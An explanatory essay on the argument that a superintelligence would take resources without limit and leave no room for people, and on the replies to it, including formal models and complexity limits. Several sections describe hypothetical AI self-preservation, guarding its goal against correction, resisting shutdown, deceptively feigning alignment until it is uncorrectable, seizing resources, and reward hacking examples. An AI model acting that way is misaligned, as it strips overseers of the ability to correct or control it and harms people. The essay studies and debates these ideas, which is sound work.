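# Would a superintelligence take resources without limit and leave no room for people, and could hard technical limits prevent it?

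## The claim, and the terms it depends on

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including planning and research. A long-running argument is that such a system would steer the world to the outcome it most prefers of those it can reach, that it would want ever more matter and energy to do so, and that the outcome would probably not include flourishing people. There are two main replies. The first is that a highly capable system need not want ever more of anything. The second is that perhaps no system will ever become that capable, because no computer can solve certain problems, because much of the world is unpredictable, or because additional intelligence brings smaller and smaller gains.

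The debate goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it would be the last invention people need make, if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave reasons to doubt that it would be docile. He argued that advanced systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources even if their goals looked harmless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom recast the reasoning as two general theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and developed them at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).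 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who dispute the book, say that it comes closer than any other text to a canonical case.

### The argument in five steps

1. A system becomes able to reshape the world.
2. It steers the world to its best reachable outcome, the one it ranks highest among those it can bring about.
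3. More resources improve that outcome.
4. Flourishing people are not part of that outcome.
5. So people lose out.

Step 1 depends on the agent's circumstances as well as its intelligence. Bostrom's case for unlimited expansion concerns a singleton, his term for a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals or opposition. It also assumes mature technology, such as self-copying space probes, which would open up much of the observable universe once the agent had built and launched a single probe. Bostrom notes that without such technology, gathering more resources may not be worthwhile, and that if an agent has equally powerful rivals, they may have already taken everything.

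Step 2 is about goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. If a woman buys a plane ticket to visit her sister, the visit is her final goal and getting the ticket is an instrumental one. She would not buy the ticket if her sister came to her instead. A machine could develop instrumental goals that nobody programmed into it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a chess robot. The robot can't play once someone turns it off, so its goal of playing good chess gives it a reason to stay on.

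Omohundro argued in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), that a capable system would steer so single-mindedly because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off. He argued that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove such flaws until it behaved as though it maximised expected utility, which means choosing the action with the best average result, weighted by probability. This argument is weaker than it looks, because, as Bostrom points out, an agent who expects nobody to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them. The philosopher Christian Tarsney assumes expected-utility maximisation in his model in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), but says he is sceptical of arguments of this kind for it.

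Instrumental convergence is the thesis behind step 3. It says that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. Bostrom compares this to filing tax returns, which people who agree about little else do because trouble with the authorities would interfere with most things anyone wants. Space, time, matter and energy are also broadly useful, and Omohundro says that more of them would help with "almost all goals". Researchers have used formal models of resource extraction to try to prove this intuition.

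A goal is open-ended if more resources always contribute a little more to it. Saving as much money as possible is open-ended, but boiling an egg is not, because the cook can stop when the egg is done. According to *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on LessWrong, a community site for writing about rationality and AI, a goal calls for every available joule of energy if, for every plan, there is an even slightly better plan that uses one joule more. Bostrom argues that even steeply declining returns could keep an agent expanding, provided that expansion also became easier.

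A goal's wording doesn't always show whether the goal is open-ended. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again to be surer that there are 32, then inspect each one, then build better instruments for the inspection. If it values nothing else more, and can keep checking without giving up anything it cares about, it never has a reason to stop. A cook who could never be certain enough that the egg was done could also keep checking forever. So step 3 depends both on an agent's goal and on how the agent handles doubt and trade-offs, and much of the disagreement about wanting ever more is about the second factor.

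Step 4 of the argument needs another thesis, orthogonality, which says that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Such skill can serve very different goals, as accounting can serve a fraudster or a hospital. A superintelligence in this sense could understand morality and still care only about the digits of pi. The thesis implies that great intelligence does not guarantee kindness, but it does not establish how likely any particular goal is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the name leads people to confuse what is possible with what is likely. Many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", and can easily move from there to the much stronger claim that a well-meaning superintelligence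 is extremely unlikely.

Orthogonality alone therefore doesn't imply that a superintelligence would leave no room for people. Yudkowsky and Soares add a claim about efficiency. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's companion website, *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that flourishing people are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem, and so survive only if they are part of the system's "most preferred reachable outcome". A system that wants paperclips might get more of them by trading with people than by doing nothing, but on LessWrong's account, trade has to be compared with the system's best alternative, which could be to use the people's atoms. Not every kind of concern for people would protect them, either. The companion website suggests that a system might grant every human wish within some small budget until somebody wishes for the end of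 humanity.

Step 5 depends on steps 3 and 4 together. A superintelligence that had no interest in people but wanted only a warehouse and a modest supply of electricity could leave them alone, and one that wanted the whole planet for people's benefit would not threaten them. In step 5, "lose out" covers several fates. Tarsney lists three ways a superhuman agent that seeks power could lead to catastrophe. People could lose control of their future, which may be a catastrophe in itself. The agent could achieve a ruinous final goal. Or it could kill or enslave people along the way so that they cannot threaten its power.

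People who appeal to technical limits deny step 1. People who reply that a capable system need not want ever more can deny step 2, 3 or 4, because the system may not maximise anything, may at some point have enough, or may value people among other things. They must refute what David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the argument, calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue instrumental goals far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

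### What "necessarily" could mean

Someone who says that a superintelligence would necessarily displace people may be making any of three claims, and they need very different evidence.

The strongest version of the claim is that every possible superintelligence would take resources without limit and leave no room for people. If orthogonality is true, this version is false, because a superintelligence could then have the flourishing of people as its final goal. Bostrom says that deliberate effort might produce one that values human welfare. Omohundro's wording comes closest to the universal claim. He writes of drives in advanced systems "of any design", and a post on his website is titled *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013). But he defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which allows exceptions. A drive to acquire resources also would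 not necessarily lead to the ruin of humanity.

A weaker claim is that displacement happens by default, unless special effort or luck prevents it. Yudkowsky and Soares make this claim, although their book's title suggests a stronger one. Their thesis, as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped in *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, is about a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". On the book's companion website, they say that humanity could in principle hit the narrow target of a system that cares about people in the right way, but they think developers in a hurry will miss it.

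LessWrong also makes a claim about defaults, but its claim is about most possible goals. As a rough threshold, it counts a strategy as convergent if at least 90 per cent of goals seem to favour it. It grants exceptions, such as an agent built to keep its impact on the world low and to pursue only goals that a bounded effort can satisfy. It also warns that a fact about the whole range of possible agents does not predict what a particular laboratory will build. This leaves a gap in the argument, because developers train systems toward goals they chose rather than drawing goals at random. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a reason to think that training will not do what its designers intend. Their reason, as paraphrased in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, is that the process that shaped a mind reveals little about what the mind will want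 in new circumstances. For example, nobody could easily have foreseen from natural selection that people would come to like sucralose or sex with contraception. Whether the comparison holds for AI training is an empirical question that counting possible goals cannot settle.

The weakest claim is that displacement is likely enough to matter. Tarsney reconstructs the argument as saying that if agents tend to seek power, and it is hard to be sure that training has removed the tendency, then before releasing a new agent, developers should not be extremely confident that it lacks the tendency. Bostrom reaches a conclusion of similar strength, that people "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence would share human values or keep its activities within bounds that suit people. Tarsney is unsure how much weight even this argument deserves, because he thinks it is unclear whether such tendencies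 will be hard to remove.

### Hard problems, in the technical sense

The reply from technical limits uses terms from computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Orthogonality also depends on a condition about computation. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, explains the thesis by supposing that aliens offer a huge payment for some outcome. If an intelligent agent could work out how to bring the outcome about for the money, an agent that wanted it for its own sake could do at least as well. This assumes that the search for a way to do it is tractable, meaning that it takes a feasible amount of computation.

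Take a delivery van that has to visit a number of addresses and return to its depot by the shortest route. Each list of addresses is an instance of the problem, and the number of addresses, n, is its size. Complexity theorists ask how the number of steps in a calculation grows as n grows. Growth is polynomial if a fixed power of n, such as n², bounds it. It is exponential if the steps multiply with every added item, as with 2ⁿ, which doubles each time. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, the difference looks like this:

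| Size n | Time for n² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.4 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 60 | 3.6 microseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware barely helps when the work grows exponentially. A computer a thousand times as fast can handle about 32 times as many items in the same time if the work for n items grows as n², but only about ten more items if it grows as 2ⁿ.

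Worst-case complexity is this growth measured on the hardest instances of each size. The class P contains the problems that some method solves in polynomial time even on those instances, such as finding the shortest road between two towns. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check. For example, if someone claims that the van can do its round in under 200 kilometres and gives the route, we can check the claim by adding up the distances. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Finding the van's shortest round is NP-hard. No polynomial-time method is known for any NP-hard problem, and most specialists expect that none exists, though nobody has proved it.

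PSPACE is a broader class, made up of the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Among the hardest is deciding, for any partly played game of Hex on a board of any size, which player can force a win. That player needs a good answer to every possible reply, through to the end of the game. Undecidable problems are harder still, because no method can solve every instance correctly, even with unlimited time and memory. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

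These classes describe how hard a problem is, regardless of who or what is solving it. Calling a problem "NP-hard" is a claim about an endless family of instances and what any method could guarantee on the worst of them. The claim is equally true for a van driver, a laptop and a superintelligence, so it can't be used to work out which of the three plans better routes. If no polynomial method exists, no degree of intelligence will find one. But Tuesday's deliveries may be an easy instance or a small one. A route one per cent longer than the shortest may also be good enough, and a heuristic, a method that usually finds good answers without guaranteeing the best, may produce it in seconds. One solver can therefore beat another every time at a problem that neither can solve perfectly. Turing's theorem likewise doesn't stop programmers from proving that particular programs stop, which they do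 every day.

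## The case that the best reachable outcome leaves people out

Omohundro expected his chess robot to keep itself switched on. He also predicted that, unless its designers took great care, it would break into other machines, copy itself onto them and steal resources, like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He expected any system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal to face the same pressures, whether engineers built it from neural networks or theorem provers.

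Self-improvement matters so much in Omohundro's account because its benefits last so long. A robot that finds a better way to search for moves will play better in every later game. Its designers might try to stop it from rewriting itself by locking it out of its own code, or by making it feel something like nausea when it considers a change. Omohundro expected neither to hold back a capable system, which would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. For example, it could build a second agent without the nausea and leave the work to that agent.

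The robot might also damage its own goal by accident when it rewrites itself. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist talks it into burning them. This change is disastrous by the standard of the agent's original goal, so the agent has a reason beforehand to guard that goal against tampering, which may include its owners' corrections. He allows for odd exceptions. For example, an agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge and tell its opponents, to deter them.

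The robot also has a use for extra resources, and if it cares only about chess, it has no reason of its own to care whom it hurts to get them. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* also gives exceptions here, such as an agent whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, but these exceptions require rather specific goals.

Bostrom chose the goal of calculating the digits of pi, which seems to require even less from the world. Pi has no last digit, so more computers running for longer will always find more of them. Bostrom concluded that an agent with such a goal would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats to itself and its goal. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, similarly speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth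 to build computers for the search, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) recount in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*.

Bostrom argues that even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have uses for the rest of the universe. It could build computers elsewhere to work out better ways of arranging the planet, and surround the planet with ever stronger defences. An agent that cared much less about the distant future than about today would still have reason to expand. Suppose it gives the distant future a thousandth of the weight it gives today, and a space probe launched at that time would use 2 units of resources and soon bring back 10. Valued from today, the probe uses 0.002 units and brings back 0.010, so it is still worth launching. Bostrom expects the agent to keep spreading until the accelerating expansion of the universe carries the remaining matter out of reach.

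Such an agent might still behave well for years, cooperating with people as long as that produced more digits of pi than harming them. But Bostrom points out that it would stop as soon as it expected more digits from destroying humanity, so its good behaviour in one situation doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another. By 2014 he had drawn a stronger conclusion from instrumental convergence than he had in 2012. In a draft paper on LessWrong, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes him as saying that "the default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe.

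Some critics object that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that someone playing a much stronger chess program can't predict its next move but can be very confident that it will win. They think people can likewise foresee that a very capable agent will gather resources without foreseeing how. Unlike the goal of chess, a future system's goal is unknown, which weakens the comparison. The argument therefore relies heavily on resources, which would be useful whatever the goal turned out to be.

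### Why people would rarely be the best means

After discussing what resources a superintelligence would take, Yudkowsky and Soares consider what it would make with them. Their argument about efficiency on the If Anyone Builds It website implies that it would nearly always have a better means to its goals than flourishing people. They intend this to rule out the possibility that people could earn a place in its most preferred reachable outcome by being useful, for example by repairing machines, answering questions or trading.

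A human mechanic who does repairs for the system needs food, air, warmth and sleep. To flourish, she also needs freedom, friends and time off, but meeting these needs doesn't itself repair anything. If the system can build a machine that does the same repairs on less energy, the mechanic is no longer the best option. Even if nothing could replace her, the most efficient arrangement might be to keep her alive and miserable. A weak system may have no alternative to employing human mechanics, but every new ability gives it more alternatives, and people would have to be better than all of them. People's usefulness to a system today is therefore weak evidence that they would be useful to a far more capable one.

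A superintelligence would not need to be hostile to people to leave them out. In a passage that appears in *IABIED Book Review*, a LessWrong review of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the system's attitude to people with people's attitude to pebbles. If people had the whole universe's resources, they would not use them to make sure that every house contained a large prime number of pebbles. They have nothing against such pebbles, but would rather use the resources for people to lead enjoyable lives. On this view, a system with sufficiently alien goals would use the resources for those goals instead, and people would go without.

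A superintelligence with some humanlike values might still produce a bad outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that shares every human value except a liking for novelty. It might work out the best possible day and repeat it forever. They use the example to show that one missing value can spoil an outcome, though they don't expect this case to happen, because engineers who could get everything else right would probably get novelty right too. They also suggest that a system with something like curiosity and a wish to conserve nature might keep humanity but change it to suit its own preferences, much as people who want to conserve nature might still get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children.

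Experimental evidence, as well as the comparison with natural selection, supports the claim that training will not give a system the goals its developers intend. *IABIED Book Review* describes an experiment the reviewer thinks the book should have used. In 2022, researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the AI still ran to the end and rarely picked up the coin. Running to the end had earned just as much reward during training as going for the coin, so training did not distinguish the two goals. The experiment shows that a system can perform perfectly in training and learn the wrong goal. But running to the end of a level is quite close to what the researchers wanted, and it takes a further argument to get from a near miss like this to a goal in which people have no place.

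### Taking resources from a region the agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the argument about resources into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, and people live in one of them. Each region has a state, and at each step the agent chooses an action in every region. That action and the region's current state determine its next state.

The agent also has a pool of resources to share out among the regions. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Resources include technology as well as energy and matter. A rocket, for instance, lets the agent act in regions it couldn't reach before. Doing nothing is always possible and needs no resources.

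The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the feasible plan with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if it gives that region the same score in every state. An agent indifferent to the human region would score a city there the same as a quarry. It may ruin the city to get resources for use elsewhere, though ruining the city does not in itself raise the total.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan that may need resources to get going but returns everything it borrows and produces something extra. Making solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually give back more energy than it took to make them. Their main theorem is about an agent that is indifferent to a region where such a plan is available. It makes three further assumptions:

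- The plan needs only resources that the agent's plan for the other regions leaves free.
- What the plan produces is enough to supply the plan for the other regions.
- With those supplies, the other regions turn out better than they could have without anything from this one.

If so, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. An agent that extracts nothing could do better by extracting the resources and using them elsewhere, because it would score higher in the other regions and the same in this one.

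Suppose that the human region would yield 10 units of energy, that extracting them uses 2, and that each unit is worth 1 to the agent. Extraction gains the agent 10 − 2 = 8, so an agent indifferent to the region will go ahead. An agent that cares about the region will leave it alone only if it values keeping it intact at more than 8. Under the paper's second theorem, an agent that cares somewhat about the region will still extract its resources if they raise the agent's score elsewhere by more than the largest difference the region's condition could make to that score.

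An agent with plenty of energy elsewhere would still gain by stripping the region. If it can collect a million units from the asteroid belt, it will do better with 1,000,008. The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that he would have to show that stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields, and they doubt that anyone could. By the estimates they cite, a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, or roughly 3 kilowatt-hours, and the living matter on it stores around ten times as much chemical energy. But the example depends on how much an extra unit is worth to the agent. If the agent already has so much that another unit is worth only 0.1, the region's 8 units are worth 0.8, and it will spare the region if it values doing so more than that.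 This is why some critics think that an AI might need to care about people only a little.

Trade works the same way. Other writers have argued that advanced systems would behave ethically because cooperation would benefit them. In the model, the agent cooperates only while cooperation brings in more than force would. If trading with people would net 6 units and seizing their resources would net 8, the agent seizes them. If people can defend themselves well enough that seizure uses up 5 units instead of 2, it nets only 5, and the agent trades. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that it is reasonable to expect cooperation from a machine not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

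An agent that cares about the human region may still be unsafe, because it may want to change that region. The paper illustrates this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits, each starting as 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it, to get one unit of energy, and can use one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible and cares about some regions more than others. If it cares nothing for the human region, and the other regions contain enough 0s to flip, it burns all of the human region's bits, or all but one. If it cares about the human region a great deal, it turns many of the bits to 1 and burns the rest. In either case at most one 0 is left, so people who wanted their region to read 0101 would not get it.

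The theorems are not difficult, as their authors admit, and will seem trivial to anyone who already agrees with Omohundro. But under the model, anyone who thinks such an agent would leave people alone has to deny either that it is indifferent to them or that it would gain more from taking their resources than it would use up in taking them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* also treats the model's simplicity as an advantage, and points out that it assumes little about how an advanced system works inside. The model does assume a great deal about how the system chooses, however. It also considers only one goal at a time, so it can't be used to determine how many possible goals favour acquiring power, a question the researcher Alexander Turner has studied with other theorems.

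### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

Developers would presumably try to give a system goals that include people's interests. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens if they include only some of those interests. The system then has a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. In the paper's example, a company that runs a content feed cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the company tells its algorithm to improve revenue and engagement. In the paper's simulation, the company's true utility, its overall score on all four, rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting level. The same happens whichever two of the four the company chooses.

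In the general model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. A robot receives a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as high as possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits will be at its lower bound. If some of an omitted attribute were left, the robot could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that does count. That would raise the proxy, so the world would not yet be in its final state. The proof doesn't require the robot to dislike the omitted attributes, or even to know about them. The result holds whether a developer wrote down the incomplete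 goal or the system learned it in training, as the AI in CoinRun did.

Take 100 units to divide between two attributes, *x* and *y*. People's true utility is ln *x* + ln *y*, where ln is the natural logarithm, a function that rises more and more slowly as its input grows and falls without limit as its input approaches zero. The proxy is simply *x*. If the robot starts with 20 units in *x* and 80 in *y* and keeps moving units into *x*, this is what happens:

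| *x* (the proxy) | *y* | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 80 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | about 0 |
| 99.999999 | 0.000001 | −9.2 |

At first the robot makes people better off. After the even split, each further unit of *x* lowers their true utility, though the proxy keeps rising. True utility can fall without limit, because the robot can always take away some of what is left of *y*. In the last two rows, the proxy improves by less than 0.01 while true utility drops by more than 9.

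Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that reducing an omitted attribute to its minimum is not always disastrous. If true utility were √*x* + √*y*, an even split would give 14.1 and putting everything into *x* would still give 10. People would be worse off, but the loss would be limited. Public sculpture is more like this square-root case. Breathable air is more like the logarithm, because below a certain amount of it, nothing else is of any use.

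Their second theorem sets out when the loss has no limit. Pick any level of utility, however low. The states of the world that are both possible and at least that good must form a compact set, which loosely means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than the chosen level. The lower bound of some omitted attribute must also be low enough for things to become that bad before the attribute reaches it. The paper gives three conditions that together guarantee compactness:

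- The more there is of an attribute, the less utility people get from spending further resources on it, and this return falls towards zero.
- Both utility and the use of resources are sums of separate amounts, one for each attribute.
- More of an attribute never becomes almost free, because each further unit uses at least some fixed amount of resources.

The example with logarithms meets all three conditions. Many things people value probably do bring smaller and smaller returns, but the second condition is less realistic, because the value of one thing often depends on another. Food is worth little to someone without clean water. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so a case that breaks one may still end in unlimited loss.

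One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to have the robot keep every omitted attribute as it is. If *x* and *y* both start at 20, with 60 units unused, the robot can raise *x* to 80 without touching *y*, and true utility rises from 6.0 to 7.4. This is hard to do because the robot would have to leave alone a long list of things that nobody has written down.

Their other remedy is to let people check on the robot at regular intervals and then give it a new proxy or switch it off. In the example, people who start with 20 of *x* and 80 of *y* could ask for more *x*, watch what happens, and stop the robot at 50. But if the robot might destroy a large amount of *y* for a tiny gain in *x*, people can be sure of not losing out only by switching it off at once, and then they gain nothing. The proof therefore assumes that the robot never takes more from *y* than it needs. It shows that people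 can keep gaining if they choose the attributes that currently matter most to them as the proxy, and if the robot changes the world slowly enough for them to update the proxy in time. With both remedies and a suitable choice of proxy each time, the process leads to the best state for people. But the robot must not interfere when people change its proxy, and Omohundro expects a capable system to interfere in order to protect its goal.

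### What both models assume

Both models describe an agent that optimises fully. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent finds the best of all feasible strategies. They grant that this makes it more or less omniscient, and that no realistic system could do it. They are confident that a sufficiently powerful system that only approximated this would very likely strip the same regions if it could work out how, but their model can't show when a system with limited computing power would start to do so. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot can approach the best state gradually, but it has to keep going until it has raised the proxy as far as possible. If it stopped at 80 units of *x* in the example, people would be no worse off than when it started.

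Benson-Tilsen and Soares also give their agent a single way of scoring the world that never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's harmful result likewise depends on people choosing a proxy goal once and never updating it, which is why updating it works as a remedy.

Nobody in either model can stop the agent. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, other agents appear only as parts of a region whose reactions the agent can predict. The agent is outside the regions, so the model has no natural way to represent someone switching the agent off. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's basic model, people can change the world only through the robot. Omohundro's argument is a reason to think that a capable system would try to create these conditions itself, by protecting its goal and keeping people from using its off switch. But it might fail, and neither model covers the struggle that would decide the outcome.

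## The case that a superintelligence need not want ever more

The agents in both models keep taking resources because nothing they care about gives them a reason to stop. Many critics doubt that a superintelligence would be like this.

*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that people who fear domination by machines are projecting an alpha male's psychology onto intelligence. Natural selection gave some primates a taste for power, he argues, but a machine could be clever without one. This objection misses Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument, which doesn't assume such a taste. The chess robot and pi calculator in their examples seek resources only as a means to other goals. A better objection is that, even if resources help with almost any goal, an agent's pursuit of them also depends on what else it cares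 about.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this objection by separating three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

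Bostrom claims that Goal Realization is true and implies Goal Pursuit. Thorstad replies that an agent usually has several goals and won't always pursue one at the expense of the rest. Money would help with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He sometimes compromises on these, but he would not abandon them even for a great gain.

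Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs a further argument about how far agents would pursue their goals. Thorstad, for example, pursues money in the sense that he wants his employer to pay him every month. Far fewer people pursue it in ways that greatly harm others, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail.

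The bank example shows that usefulness alone doesn't determine what an agent will do. How far it applies to a superintelligence depends on how strong the agent's scruples are. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's second theorem covers an agent with some concern for people, and that agent still takes their resources if the gain elsewhere is large enough. A superintelligence might gain much more than the contents of a bank. Thorstad also has human scruples, which a machine might lack if the orthogonality thesis is true.

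Even Goal Realization has critics. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and questions whether existing accounts support a dangerous form of convergence.

### Would training produce so dangerous an agent?

Defenders often argue for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit using what Thorstad calls the argument from misalignment. Its premises are that humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents, and that such agents would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

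Thorstad objects that "misaligned" has to mean something much stronger in the second premise than in the first. If an agent is misaligned whenever it has a goal people would find undesirable, developers will very probably deploy some misaligned agents. An agent that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would qualify, but that flaw is no reason to expect it to seize power. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent minds some forms of human disempowerment much less than it should. In "rapid swamping", it values something else so highly that an amount it could feasibly get would outweigh the harm of disempowering people.

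Suppose an agent counts human disempowerment as a loss of 1,000 and each new data centre as a gain of 1. If it could build 5,000 data centres by disempowering people, the gain would far outweigh the loss. If it placed no value on data centres beyond the hundredth, the gain could never exceed 100, which is less than the loss. A small error in an agent's values that could be disastrous if it always wanted more may therefore be harmless if its wants can be satisfied.

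One reason to expect severe misalignment is reward mis-specification, in which developers reward a system for a proxy for what they want. In one experiment that Thorstad cites, researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of tomatoes that looked unwatered. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence whose goal is to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

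Thorstad agrees that such errors would be easy to make if developers had to write a goal as a simple formula. But he sees no reason to assume that they would have to give a superintelligence its goals this way, because language models already understand a good deal of morality. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best, what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose only goal was the one in Russell's example. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused, explaining that the aim was to save lives and end suffering.

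This is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would act, because a system can understand what people want without wanting it too. Bostrom makes this point in a passage quoted in a commentary on his book by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). An AI with the final goal of making people happy might know that its programmers didn't mean for it to put electrodes in people's brains. It would still have the goal they wrote, and might use its knowledge of what they meant to pretend to share their aims until it was too strong for them to correct.

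However, understanding what is good may make an AI more likely to have good motives. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues this in a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that he wrote shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic. Natural selection couldn't make people directly want to spread their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept of genes. Language models, by contrast, learn what honesty and harmlessness mean from human writing early in training. Carlsmith thinks this makes their motives more likely to form around those concepts but doesn't guarantee it.

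The other reason to expect severe misalignment is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system does well in training but has learned a goal that makes it behave badly elsewhere, as the AI in CoinRun did. Thorstad describes an agent trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to chop wood as fast as possible in places full of trees, then deforested places with fewer.

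Thorstad replies that many of these examples depend on very simple systems. He expects more capable systems trained in a wider range of situations to make fewer such errors, and he says that no known error is nearly as severe as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires. But training may not include the situation that matters most, a real opportunity to seize power, because developers can't safely stage one. Thorstad also grants that some bad goals may escape detection, since a system that wanted to disempower people would have no reason to say so. His objections show that the argument from misalignment is incomplete, but not that severe misalignment is unlikely. He raises related objections to theorems about power-seeking, and cites Gallow's conclusion that nobody can derive dangerous power-seeking without substantive assumptions about what agents are like.

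### Agents that would have enough

Other critics describe agents that would stop acquiring resources, or never start.

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any result that is good enough. *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a LessWrong post, describes one that values every paperclip equally and has a target expected value of 9. It is satisfied once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten paperclips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* introduces research on a related design, whose simplest goal is to make the expected value of some quantity equal a set target. For such an agent, expecting too many paperclips would be as much of a miss as expecting too few. But it could still meet a target of one million by tossing a coin between making no paperclips and making two million.

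An agent might also care so little about the future that expansion isn't worth the wait. Bostrom's argument that discounting wouldn't stop expansion works only if the resources come back quickly enough. Suppose an agent values a unit of resources next year at half a unit now, and a probe uses 2 units and brings back 10. If the 10 arrive after one year, they are worth 5 at launch, so the agent sends the probe. If they arrive after five years, they are worth only about 0.3, so it doesn't, and the comparison is the same whenever it considers a launch. Bostrom grants that a very high discount rate could dissuade a singleton from developing some technologies, as could a final value that required it to abstain from them.

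Some agents might want resources but refuse certain ways of getting them. Carlsmith describes an agent that rejects any action that involves lying. It might refuse to lie today even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later, because it isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number it tells. An agent with a similar rule against seizing power could reject a coup without calculating how many resources it would gain.

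Thorstad also describes an agent that prefers to be off. It values shutdown at 3 and every other available state at 2 or less, so it has no use for survival and shuts itself down as soon as it can. A shutdown-seeking agent could still be dangerous, though. If it couldn't switch itself off, it might threaten people until they did, and if it cared about staying off, it might try to disable anyone who could switch it on again.

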